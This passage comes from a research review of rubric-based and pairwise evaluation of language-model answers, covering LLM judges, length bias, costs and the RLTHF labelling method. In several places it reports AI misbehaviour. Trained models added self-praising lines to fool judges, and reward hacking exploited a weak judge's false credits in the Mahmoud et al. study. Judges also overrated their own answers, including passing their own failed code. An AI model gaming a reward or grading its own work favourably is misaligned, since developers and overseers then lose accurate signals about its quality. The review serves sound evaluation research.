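The last two rows of the table suggest that models can write criteria as well as physicians can. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *RubricBench*, using 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets. They chose difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Most of the final rubrics have four to six criteria.

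Judges without a rubric picked the better answer in only 40% to 47% of pairs, worse than guessing. Judges that first wrote their own criteria reached about 58%. The reported accuracy gap between model-written and human-written rubrics was 27%. More computing power kept improving results with the human-written rubrics but did little for the model-written ones.

Models could turn explicit instructions into criteria but often missed unstated requirements. For example, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes, even if the request doesn't mention them.

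RubricBench's models wrote rubrics from the prompt alone, while Gunjal and colleagues' best rubrics came from a model that had a reference answer. Without the reference answer, the score fell from 35.9% to 32.0%, although rubrics from GPT-4o, the best model tested without references, still reached 34.2%. RubricBench also selected pairs that mislead judges, so a missing criterion would matter more there than on ordinary answers.

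If the reference answer matters most, an expert might do better to write a good answer and let a model derive the criteria from it. A model can also derive criteria from a published document. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a model read research papers and extract from each a research goal and 15 criteria for a good plan. A second model kept the best ten. Machine learning experts approved 84% of the criteria, and for 70% of goals they preferred plans from the model trained with these criteria to the original model's.

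The expert study took 225 hours, which would cost a client about $35,000 at Mercor's average pay and margin. Having experts write rubrics for all 6,872 machine learning goals in the training set, at an hour each, would cost about $1.1 million. But at a 16% rejection rate, an expert would reject one or two criteria in a typical ten-item rubric, and training rewards those too.

Another approach is to let a model compare answers before it writes criteria. Rezaei and colleagues started from human-written rubrics and added to them during training:

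1. The model in training and an earlier version of it each answer the prompt eight times.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the important differences into new criteria, gives each a weight, and merges duplicates. This leaves about eight new criteria per prompt.
4. A judge scores the answers with the old and new criteria together.

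Comparing older and newer answers side by side can catch faults that nobody predicted. In earlier work, models trained with rubrics learned to add lines praising their own answers, such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which fooled the judge. A rubric writer is unlikely to anticipate this, but such a line stands out next to an older answer without it.

The method improved results by up to 8% over the human-written rubrics alone. Rezaei and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect some benefit. If the true reward is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in each training update has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a correct criterion therefore lowers that limit, but the argument doesn't cover incorrect criteria.

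RubricBench kept its annotators from seeing the answers so that they wouldn't write criteria to justify a favourite. The online method carries this risk. If o3-mini is biased toward longer answers, it could write that bias into a criterion, and training would then reward length. The results also don't show that models can replace human rubric writers, because the new criteria supplemented human ones.

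### How strong the judge must be

With a good rubric, the judge may need little ability of its own. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) kept the rubrics the same and varied the judge. Six versions of two inexpensive models, differing in how much reasoning they did, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Each version then graded all the answers three times.

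Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences between judges explained 0.2%. More reasoning raised the scores of a model's own answers by up to 14.3 points out of 100, but changed the scores it gave as a judge by at most 0.6 points. Six expensive judges gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones.

Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Removing the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed reliability, which went from 0.880 to 0.888 on a scale where 1 means that all judges give the same scores. Removing the official answer as well lowered reliability to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4 points. This fits the results of Krumdick and colleagues, whose judges depended heavily on a reference answer when they couldn't solve the question themselves.

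Lin had no human graders, so the study shows that the judges agreed with each other but doesn't show whether teachers would agree with them. The judges did give empty answers zero every time and official answers 99% of the marks on average. The cheap judges were 2026 models, and older or smaller ones might not do as well.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found in *Judging the Judges* that the choice of judge mattered much more in training. They trained five versions of the same small model, each with a different judge, using the medical rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, and tested them on the English part of HealthBench. The untrained model scored 25.7% and the trained versions scored between 29.6% and 33.9%, so the best judge produced about twice the gain of the worst.

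Training with some judges led to very long answers. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, 97% of answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters after training, up from 4% before. With GPT-4o-mini, a length penalty cut the average answer length by more than half and slightly raised the score.

Averaging two judges' ratings gave 30.7%, between their separate results. Ignoring the roughly 5% of answers with the most disagreement raised the result to 34.7%. The best combination, which also gave more weight to confident ratings, reached 36.4%. GPT-4o-mini did all the final marking, so these differences partly reflect its preferences.

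The two studies are compatible because Lin's models wrote their exam answers without feedback from a judge. In training, a model is rewarded for mistakes its judge misses, and over thousands of attempts even a rare error can become common.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training one model with a weak judge and another with a strong one. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the judges' verdicts. The table shows the medical results.

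| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | rose from 39% to 65% | stayed between 15% and 21% |
| HealthBench score | peaked at 29.3%, then fell | 31.6% and still rising |

The second row covers criteria that the judge had not credited at the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. By the end of training, nearly two thirds of the weak judge's new credits were wrong by the panel's standard. But its scores kept rising, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen no reason to stop training.

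Both judges made similar mistakes, but the weak one made about seven times as many. In a third of the cases, a criterion had two parts and the judge gave credit to an answer that met only one. For example, it might mark "call an ambulance and don't drive" as met when the answer mentioned only the ambulance. Rubric writers can prevent this by splitting such criteria, as the chest-pain rubric does. In other cases the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for discussing the right topic without making the required point.

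### Cheaper judges

GPT-OSS-120B costs substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini, which is one reason developers still use weak judges. Xie and colleagues tried to get better verdicts from very small models. They found that the internal activity of Qwen3-1.7B often seems to reflect whether an answer meets a criterion, even when the model writes the wrong verdict. They therefore trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the verdict from that activity.

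On science questions, the probe reached a macro F1 of 0.835, compared with 0.443 for the small model's written verdicts and 0.609 for those of a model almost five times as large. When used as the training reward, the probe raised another model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. The larger judge raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much judging time.

GPT-4o supplied the labels for training and testing the probe, so these scores measure how well the probe imitates GPT-4o. The probe would copy GPT-4o's biases too. When people checked 100 answers from a general set of questions, they agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of criteria, weighted by importance.

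Rao and Callison-Burch tested a different kind of cheap judge, which they call a decision model. It reads an answer and a rubric and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing any text. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models on human-marked samples from seven benchmarks. The table shows how often four of the judges matched the majority of physicians on the HealthBench sample, and what each judge cost in total across all the samples.

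| Judge | Matched physicians, HealthBench | Cost of about 5,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 77.1% | $0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.4% | $1.83 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.4% | $4.16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.6% | $20.48 |

On HealthBench, only Luna differed significantly from Jev. Across the study, the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but they were significantly more accurate in at most 6 of the 27 comparisons with each decision model.

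The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. On the items that Jev got wrong most confidently, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent.

Some of the shared error was strictness. On six of the seven samples with graded scales, such as essay marks, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks on average than people did. The human raters may have followed conventions that were not in the written criteria. If a judge is equally strict with every answer, the ranking stays the same, but fewer answers will reach a fixed pass mark.

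Model judges can also be too lenient. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in 10.3% of its medical verdicts and wrongly withheld it in 6.8%. Developers need to check whether a judge is too strict or too lenient on their own task.

### Judges that mark their own answers

A detailed rubric reduces self-preference but doesn't remove it. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge their own and each other's answers, starting with programming tasks, where software tests give a definite result. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate, but it was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code as when an unrelated model had.

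HealthBench has no such definite results, so the researchers compared each judge with the majority verdict of five large models. Self-preference changed scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4. Differences between leading models can be smaller than that. Llama 4 Maverick, however, graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

Criteria with negative points were especially vulnerable to bias. In the chest-pain example, a judge that overlooked its own advice to wait would raise answer A's score from 35% to 75%. Bias was also greater for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy.

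Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers directly, perhaps because they could more easily recognise their own. A majority vote of judges from different developers reduced but did not eliminate the bias in rubric grading. As a check, *JHealthBench-L* reports a second judge's ranking whenever the main judge and the model under test come from the same developer.

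## Pairwise comparison against rubrics in a study of 51 lawyers

The physicians who wrote HealthBench's rubrics had to say in advance what a good answer contains, whereas someone comparing two answers only has to recognise the better one. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 30 legal tasks with the same pool of 51 lawyers, who gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise comparisons. NVIDIA's annotators had also judged answers in two ways, but on general questions and without criteria written for each task.

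The lawyers' comparisons matched the intended order of the answers much better than their rubric scores did, and took less than half the time. However, the better answers were also longer, which may account for much of the difference.

### Building answers of known quality

To find out whether lawyers' comparisons or rubrics measure quality better, researchers need to know which answers are better. If either method sets that standard, it wins by definition. Court results don't help much either, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. Yang and colleagues therefore created the differences in quality themselves.

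The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, the legal AI company Harvey's private test set. Sixteen concerned transactions, such as redrafting an indemnification clause, and fourteen concerned litigation, such as outlining objections to a subpoena. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. Its instructions set six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". The researchers generated 50 answers per task at each level, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

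A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences in quality realistic. The researchers also checked them with GPT-5.4, which preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67. With some other ways of varying quality, it preferred the better answer up to 90% of the time, but the researchers wanted differences that weren't obvious.

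The lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at large law firms that contributed their time, and 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared the three possible pairs. The lawyers switched methods between tasks and never used both on the same task, so their scores could not influence their comparisons.

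### How a 67% win rate becomes a correlation of 0.91

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate of the higher-level answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Tasks with good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Tasks with excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

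The win rate measures single judgments. It is the share of pairs in which a lawyer chose the higher-level answer or gave it more points, with tied scores counting as half. Guessing would give 50%.

The rank correlation measures what many lawyers achieve together. For each task, Yang and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the comparisons and averaged all the rubric scores, which gave each method one ranking of the three levels. They compared that ranking with the intended one using Spearman's rank correlation. With three levels, the formula is:

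correlation = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 4

A perfect ranking scores 1. If two neighbouring levels swap, each is off by one rank, and the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A complete reversal scores −1. If 25 of the 30 tasks had a perfect ranking and the other five had one such swap each, the average would be 0.917, which is close to the actual result for comparisons.

Individual lawyers were only modestly accurate, but pooling their comparisons produced a nearly perfect ranking. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time and they err independently, a majority of 17 is right 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons in the table were right 91% of the time on average. For the rubrics' win rate of 54.2%, the same calculation gives only 64%, and the pooled rubric scores did slightly worse.

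The two correlations therefore overstate the difference between the methods for a single lawyer. The win rates are more relevant to a developer who can collect only one label per pair. Two lawyers who compared the same levels on the same task agreed only 55% of the time, about the rate expected from independent judges with 66.9% accuracy.

More lawyers would not necessarily have rescued the rubrics, because averaging cannot correct criteria that reward the wrong things.

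Comparisons had the smallest advantage among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, whose win rates were 55.7% with comparisons and 50.6% with rubrics. For those with four to seven years, the rates were 74.3% and 55.5%. The study doesn't explain the difference. Senior lawyers may value brevity more, which would have lowered their win rates.

### Why the rubrics separated the levels so poorly

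Most criteria did not distinguish excellent answers from intermediate ones. When Yang and colleagues compared the points that the two received on the same criterion, 75% of the comparisons were ties. The excellent answer got more points in 14% and fewer in 11%. On a rubric with 12 criteria, the two answers would tie on about nine, and on the other three the excellent answer would score higher only slightly more often than lower.

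The researchers examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 67 matched one of the six qualities they had varied, mostly completeness. Scores varied widely rather than clustering at full marks. But lawyers who scored the same answer agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.44, so part of the variation was disagreement between lawyers.

The study tested only this one set of rubrics, and better ones might have done better. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) objects that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Nagl also points out that the instructions raised or lowered all six qualities together. Real answers differ in which legal issues they address, and rubrics are designed to pick that up. Yang and colleagues did test answers that were strong on some qualities and weak on others. Comparisons still had a higher win rate than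 rubrics, 58% against 45%, but GPT-5.4 was the only judge.

The results differ for students' work. Nagl describes a study of 205 answers from four US law school exams, in which GPT-5 graded with the professor's rubric and tracked the professor's grades closely. It did no better when it compared answers using the rubric. A professor also needs reasons to give the student and a grade that doesn't depend on the other students, which a preference alone doesn't provide.

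Harvey supplied the tasks and rubrics for the lawyers' study, and Snorkel AI supplied most of the lawyers. Each company also has an employee among the authors. Neither has an obvious interest in comparisons doing better than rubrics, and the result is unfavorable to Harvey's rubrics. The larger concern is that the result may apply only to those rubrics. The answers and judgments are public, so other researchers can score the same answers with new rubrics.

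### The same test with model judges

Yang and colleagues repeated the test with eight model judges, all of which did better with comparisons. The table shows five of them.

| Judge | Win rate, comparisons | Win rate, rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
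| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

With the rubrics, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent answers above intermediate ones in only 37% of tasks, which is worse than chance, because of the criteria that deduct points. From intermediate to excellent answers, the average number of points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but its deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the net score fell from 7.5 to 7.3. Longer answers may contain more to criticize. Without the deductions, GPT-5.4 ranked excellent above intermediate in 83% of tasks. For the lawyers, the same change only raised the figure from 57% to 63%. A developer whose model judge gives odd rubric scores should check the penalties before abandoning the rubric.

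The high win rates for comparisons should also be read with caution, because the higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons. A judge who always chose the longer answer would therefore beat every judge in the table.

### How much of the advantage went with length

Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their earlier pairs again, with the lengths reversed. Claude rewrote the weaker answer so that it was now longer than the excellent one by as many words as it had been shorter, while the excellent answer stayed the same. If the excellent answer had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000.

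The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. The researchers split the result into a part that goes with length (L) and a part that doesn't (Q), assuming that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it:

- before: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
- after: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving these gives L = 13.3 points and Q = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. With so few lawyers, the share could be anywhere from 44% to 94%.

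If both answers were equally long, the estimated win rate would be 57.0%. A majority of 17 lawyers would then get a pair right about 72% of the time instead of 93%. A 57.0% win rate is not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. Length may have raised the rubric figure too, but nobody repeated the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed.

The lawyers' speed also suggests that they judged the answers partly on appearance. Judging by the typical gaps in length, many answers were well over a thousand words long. At the median time, a lawyer spent less than six minutes on all three comparisons for a task, which is too little to read three such answers closely. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that shortcuts such as favouring the longer answer may explain part of the time saved.

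This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A good legal memo often covers exceptions and competing readings, which takes space. If the rewritten answers contained more useful analysis, the lawyers were right to change their minds.

### When length is a bias

Collecting more comparisons of the same answers would not settle the matter. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show why. A common correction for length bias adds a term to the gap in the Bradley–Terry model:

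gap = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (length of A − length of B)

Here c is the judge's preference for length. Suppose A is one unit longer than B and wins 73% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1. A could be better by 1 with c at 0, or the two answers could be equally good with c at 1. The expected votes are the same in both cases, and in any mixture of the two. Xu and colleagues learned nothing more about c when they increased the number of model verdicts 26-fold.

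Software intended to remove length bias using only comparison data therefore relies on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. Whether the correction helps depends on whether that assumption is true.

- LLMBar is a test that includes pairs built so that the worse answer looks more attractive. On one group of these, a correction fitted with the help of human labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with people from 58% to 86%.
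- SummEval contains summaries scored by people, who tended to give longer ones higher marks. There, a correction made without human labels lowered the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%.

The first of Xu and colleagues' two solutions is to collect a few trusted labels and apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with them at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more trusted labels, this check never wrongly turned the correction on in 6,000 trials. But even with 40 labels, it turned the correction on in only 59% of the trials where length was misleading.

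The second solution is to write the same content at two lengths. Quality is then the same for both versions, so it cancels out of the formula, and the judge's preference between them measures c directly. The lawyers' follow-up came close to this design, but its longer answers also added new content. A stricter version would show lawyers the same memo with and without padding.

The bias also varies between judges. Xu and colleagues tested 15 models on short answers whose quality was the number of true statements minus false ones. Some answers also had elaborate wording that added no information. GPT-4o-mini clearly favoured these, while Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did. This is weak evidence that Opus's 89.0% on the legal tasks reflects more than length, since its result in Xu's test comes from a single set of 30 answers.

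### Seeing two answers at once

A judge can see two answers side by side and score each one separately. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Meta with 47 language varieties. People rated each answer in a pair from 1 to 5 on qualities such as fluency and local accuracy. Model judges then rated the same answers, one at a time or in pairs, with or without a detailed rubric. The researchers inferred each judge's preference, including ties, from its two ratings. The table shows how often that preference matched people's.

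| Judge | One at a time, no rubric | One at a time, rubric | Side by side, no rubric | Side by side, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.7% | 41.7% | 57.0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 42.9% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 45.1% | 58.0% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.5% | 37.4% | 56.3% | 55.3% |

Seeing both answers helped judges far more than having the rubric. Across eight judges, the rubric added about 2.5 points on average when they saw one answer and about 1 point when they saw two. Seeing both answers also brought their ratings closer to people's, so a second answer is useful even to a developer who only wants scores. Showing judges three graded examples instead of a second answer improved their preferences much less.

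However, the annotators had also seen both answers together. Their ratings probably reflect the contrast between the two answers, which a model given only one cannot reproduce. Part of the gain may come from presenting the answers to the model the same way the annotators saw them.

Comparisons can also help by removing differences in strictness between judges. In *K-Bench* (2026), three model judges ranked 1,602 answers to scientific requests in nearly the same order, but their average scores differed by as much as one point. Comparing only scores from the same judge on the same task removed this difference without asking the judges for new comparisons. Such differences can't explain the rubrics' weak result with lawyers, because the win rate already compares scores from the same lawyer.

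Judges can disagree about which system is better as well as about how harshly to mark. Anand (2026) studied this in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, using 350,000 judgments. When a single judge rates every answer, adding questions eventually stops making the ranking of systems more reliable, because another judge would favour different systems. On one popular test, reliability could not rise above 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even with current judges. With pairwise comparisons the limit was 0.99, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Anand measured consistency between judges, so a shared preference for longer answers would have counted as reliability.

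### Better order or a better pass mark

A study of peer review shows that pairwise comparisons can look better than ratings without producing a better ranking. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini assess 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine learning conference, from their abstracts. The model rated each paper from 1 to 10 and separately compared papers in pairs. The researchers converted the comparisons to Elo ratings on the same scale.

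Both methods ranked the papers about equally well. The correlation with reviewers' scores was 0.42 for ratings and 0.41 for comparisons. With a pass mark of 6, though, the comparisons rejected 66.4% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while the ratings rejected only 4.3% because GPT-4o-mini had rated almost every paper at least a 6.

Huang and Zhou then repeated the test on 11,513 papers and moved each method's pass mark so that it rejected 59.5% of them, the same share as the reviewers. This did not change how each method ranked the papers. Kappa rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for the ratings but reached only 0.079 for the comparisons. The comparisons' earlier advantage had come from where the scores fell relative to the pass mark, partly because the researchers had stretched the Elo ratings to fill the whole scale.

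On the smaller set, ratings also did better with the same number of model calls. Averaging five ratings per paper raised the ratings' correlation to 0.48. But neither method was good enough to decide which papers to accept, since rejecting every paper would have been more accurate on the full set. The result comes from one inexpensive model.

The same adjustment could not remove the comparisons' advantage in the lawyers' study, because rank correlations and win rates depend only on order. The two studies differ in the judge, the material and the kind of absolute score, so they don't show that either method is better everywhere.

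### The cost of comparing many answers

Comparing every pair among n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, while scoring them takes n. At the lawyers' median times, the two methods take equally long when:

1.92 × n(n − 1)/2 = 4.73 × n, so n = 1 + 2 × 4.73/1.92 = 5.9

Comparisons are therefore faster for up to five answers, and rubrics are faster for six or more, not counting the time needed to write the rubric. Nagl cites a Chinese legal test in which each task, including its rubric, took experts about three hours to create. The last column uses that figure, which is probably too high for the rubric alone.

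| Answers to one task | Comparing every pair | Scoring with an existing rubric | Writing a rubric, then scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 minutes | 14 minutes | 194 minutes |
| 6 | 29 minutes | 28 minutes | 208 minutes |
| 17 | 261 minutes | 80 minutes | 260 minutes |
| 50 | 2,352 minutes | 237 minutes | 417 minutes |

With a new rubric, the methods break even at about 17 answers. Yang and colleagues value the time of Snorkel AI's lawyers at $125 an hour, so a comparison costs $4.00 and a rubric score costs $9.85. At the $1,000 an hour they assume for the law firms' lawyers, a comparison costs $32 and a rubric score $79. These are medians, and some judgments took much longer, so a budget should allow more.

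Ranking doesn't require comparing every pair. Huang and Zhou ranked their 232 papers with 1,160 of the 26,796 possible comparisons. Each paper appeared in ten comparisons on average, which works out to five comparisons per paper because each one covers two papers. At the lawyers' speeds, five comparisons take 9.6 minutes, about twice as long as one rubric score. Comparisons take less time than rubric scoring only if each answer appears in fewer than about five of them. Having a model apply the rubric, as HealthBench does, reduces human scoring time and so favours rubrics further.

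The lawyers' times may not carry over to larger tasks. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests models on tasks from 44 occupations, such as producing spreadsheets, legal documents and slide decks, which take professionals seven hours on average. Experts compared the results without being told who had produced them, and each comparison took more than an hour. When so much of the time goes into reading, comparing two pieces of work could take longer than scoring one against a rubric. OpenAI did not test rubrics on these tasks.

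An expert's first review of a task took 109 minutes on average, which would cost $86 at median US wages. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At $86 each, testing one model would cost about $170,000. Later reviews of the same task may be quicker, but experts with an average of 14 years' experience probably charge more than the median wage.

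OpenAI therefore built an automated grader based on GPT-5. To measure agreement, the researchers coded a win for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then used:

agreement = 1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|

When one rater calls a tie and the other picks a winner, that counts as half agreement. The grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the grader was 16 points above chance and the experts were 21 points above it, so the grader achieved only about three quarters of the experts' agreement beyond chance. It agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because it favoured answers like its own. The researchers excluded 12 tasks that it could not grade reliably, including some that required internet access.

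*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reused the tasks with a newer and cheaper judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. It matched experts' verdicts in 23 of 32 comparisons (72%), but with so few comparisons, its true agreement rate could be between about 55% and 84%. OpenAI still recommends expert comparisons for these tasks and offers its grader only as a cheaper approximation.

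## Sending only the hard cases to people in RLTHF

In *RLTHF* (short for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback"), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft developed a method in which a model labels the whole dataset and people correct only the labels that are probably wrong. OpenAI's GDPval grader, by contrast, replaces the experts on every comparison or on none. RLTHF was designed for companies that adapt a language model to their own needs, where privacy rules may let only a few in-house experts read the data.

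### Finding the labels that don't fit

The method has to guess which labels are wrong without checking them all. It relies on a reward model's tendency to learn what most of its training labels have in common, which means it can disagree with some of them. If GPT-4o usually prefers summaries that include the main point but slips on one pair, the reward model will probably score the other summary higher. The loop works like this:

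1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every pair, following a short description of the task and the criteria.
2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels.
3. The reward model scores the same pairs. A program subtracts the score of the "worse" answer from the score of the "better" one and ranks the pairs by this difference.
4. The program finds the points where the ranked curve bends sharply. Labels above the upper bend are mostly right, and labels below the lower bend are often wrong.
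5. At the very bottom, where the reward model disagrees most strongly, the program flips the labels without asking anyone. People label pairs just above this region.
6. The next training set contains the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and the model-labelled pairs that rank well above the lower bend. Doubtful pairs sit out this round of training but return for the next ranking.
7. The researchers train a new reward model on this set and go back to step 3.

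The cut-off for automatic flipping is the negative of the difference at the upper bend, so if the bend is at 2, the cut-off is −2. Four invented pairs show the possible outcomes.

| Score difference | What happens to the pair |
|---|---|
| 3.1 | keeps GPT-4o's label and joins the next training set |
| 0.4 | sits out the next round of training |
| −1.7 | goes to a person |
| −2.6 | gets the opposite label automatically |

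Xu and colleagues ran the loop on a random quarter of each dataset, then had the final reward model label the whole dataset. In each round, people labelled 4% of the quarter, or 1% of the full dataset. The headline figure of 6% human labels is easy to misread because it is a share of the full dataset, and amounts to about 24% of the pairs in the quarter where the loop ran.

### Accuracy with 6% or 7% human labels

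The researchers used Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and TL;DR, a dataset in which people compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table shows how often the reward models agreed with the reference labels on separate test pairs.

| Training labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| RLTHF, with 6% (HH-RLHF) or 7% (TL;DR) human labels | 89.6% | 88.0% |
| Full dataset, relabelled by the RLTHF reward model | 91.8% | 89.6% |

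The researchers also added the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs. RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label as random selection did on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, so the random labels must have added only about one or two points.

A second experiment conflicts with that comparison's suggestion that choosing the right pairs is what matters. In it, the researchers removed parts of the method and ran five rounds, starting from labels by the weaker GPT-4o mini.

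| Version | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, but no repetition or holding back | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeting the hard pairs for human labeling added almost nothing by itself. The human labels helped only when the researchers also repeated them and kept doubtful pairs out of training. Otherwise, the far more numerous model labels outweighed them. The paper describes the random baseline as GPT labels plus human labels on randomly chosen pairs, apparently without either step. A fairer test of targeting would repeat the baseline's human labels four times and exclude the same doubtful pairs from training.

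Counting each human label once or eight times worked less well than settings in between. Spreading the human labels over several rounds was up to 4.2 points better than collecting them all at once. The choice of model for the first labels mattered less. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind on HH-RLHF and 5.6 behind on TL;DR, but the gap had practically disappeared once people had labelled 10% of the data.

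### Did the finished models improve?

Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on each set of labels using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs and needs no separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before DPO on about 4,000 test prompts.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
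|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, as originally collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF even outperformed the full set of cleaned human labels. The researchers attribute this to leaving doubtful pairs out of the reward model's training data. The lead is just over two points on each dataset, about twice the sampling error of the difference, so it is weaker evidence than the gap between RLTHF and GPT-4o's labels on HH-RLHF.

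### Human labels that a reward model had changed

The last row of the table comes from a step described in the paper's appendix. Nobody labelled new pairs for the study, so when the loop required a human label, the researchers used the dataset's existing label, which they had sometimes changed. They had first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then flipped the labels that conflicted with its predictions, 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. All the experiments used the resulting labels as the ground truth.

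After such a flip, every label matches the preference of the reward model that did the cleaning. The 89.6% accuracy therefore measures how well one reward model reproduces another's preferences. This is easier than predicting people's choices, because a reward model always labels the same pair the same way, while people are sometimes inconsistent or careless.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a quarter of the HH-RLHF test labels were flipped and RLTHF's errors were unrelated to the flips. Its agreement with the original human labels would then be:

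0.896 × 0.75 + 0.104 × 0.25 = 69.8%

The same calculation for GPT-4o's labels gives 62.4%, so the gain would fall from 14.9 points to about 7.5. On TL;DR, the gain would fall from 9.2 points to 5.5. The real figures could be higher or lower, because the flipped pairs are probably harder than average.

The researchers cleaned the labels because both datasets contain many labelling mistakes, which end up among the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people. The original labels on those pairs would therefore have been unusually bad. The researchers expect that people with fewer pairs to judge would make fewer mistakes. The higher win rates after cleaning also suggest that the flips corrected more labels than they made wrong.

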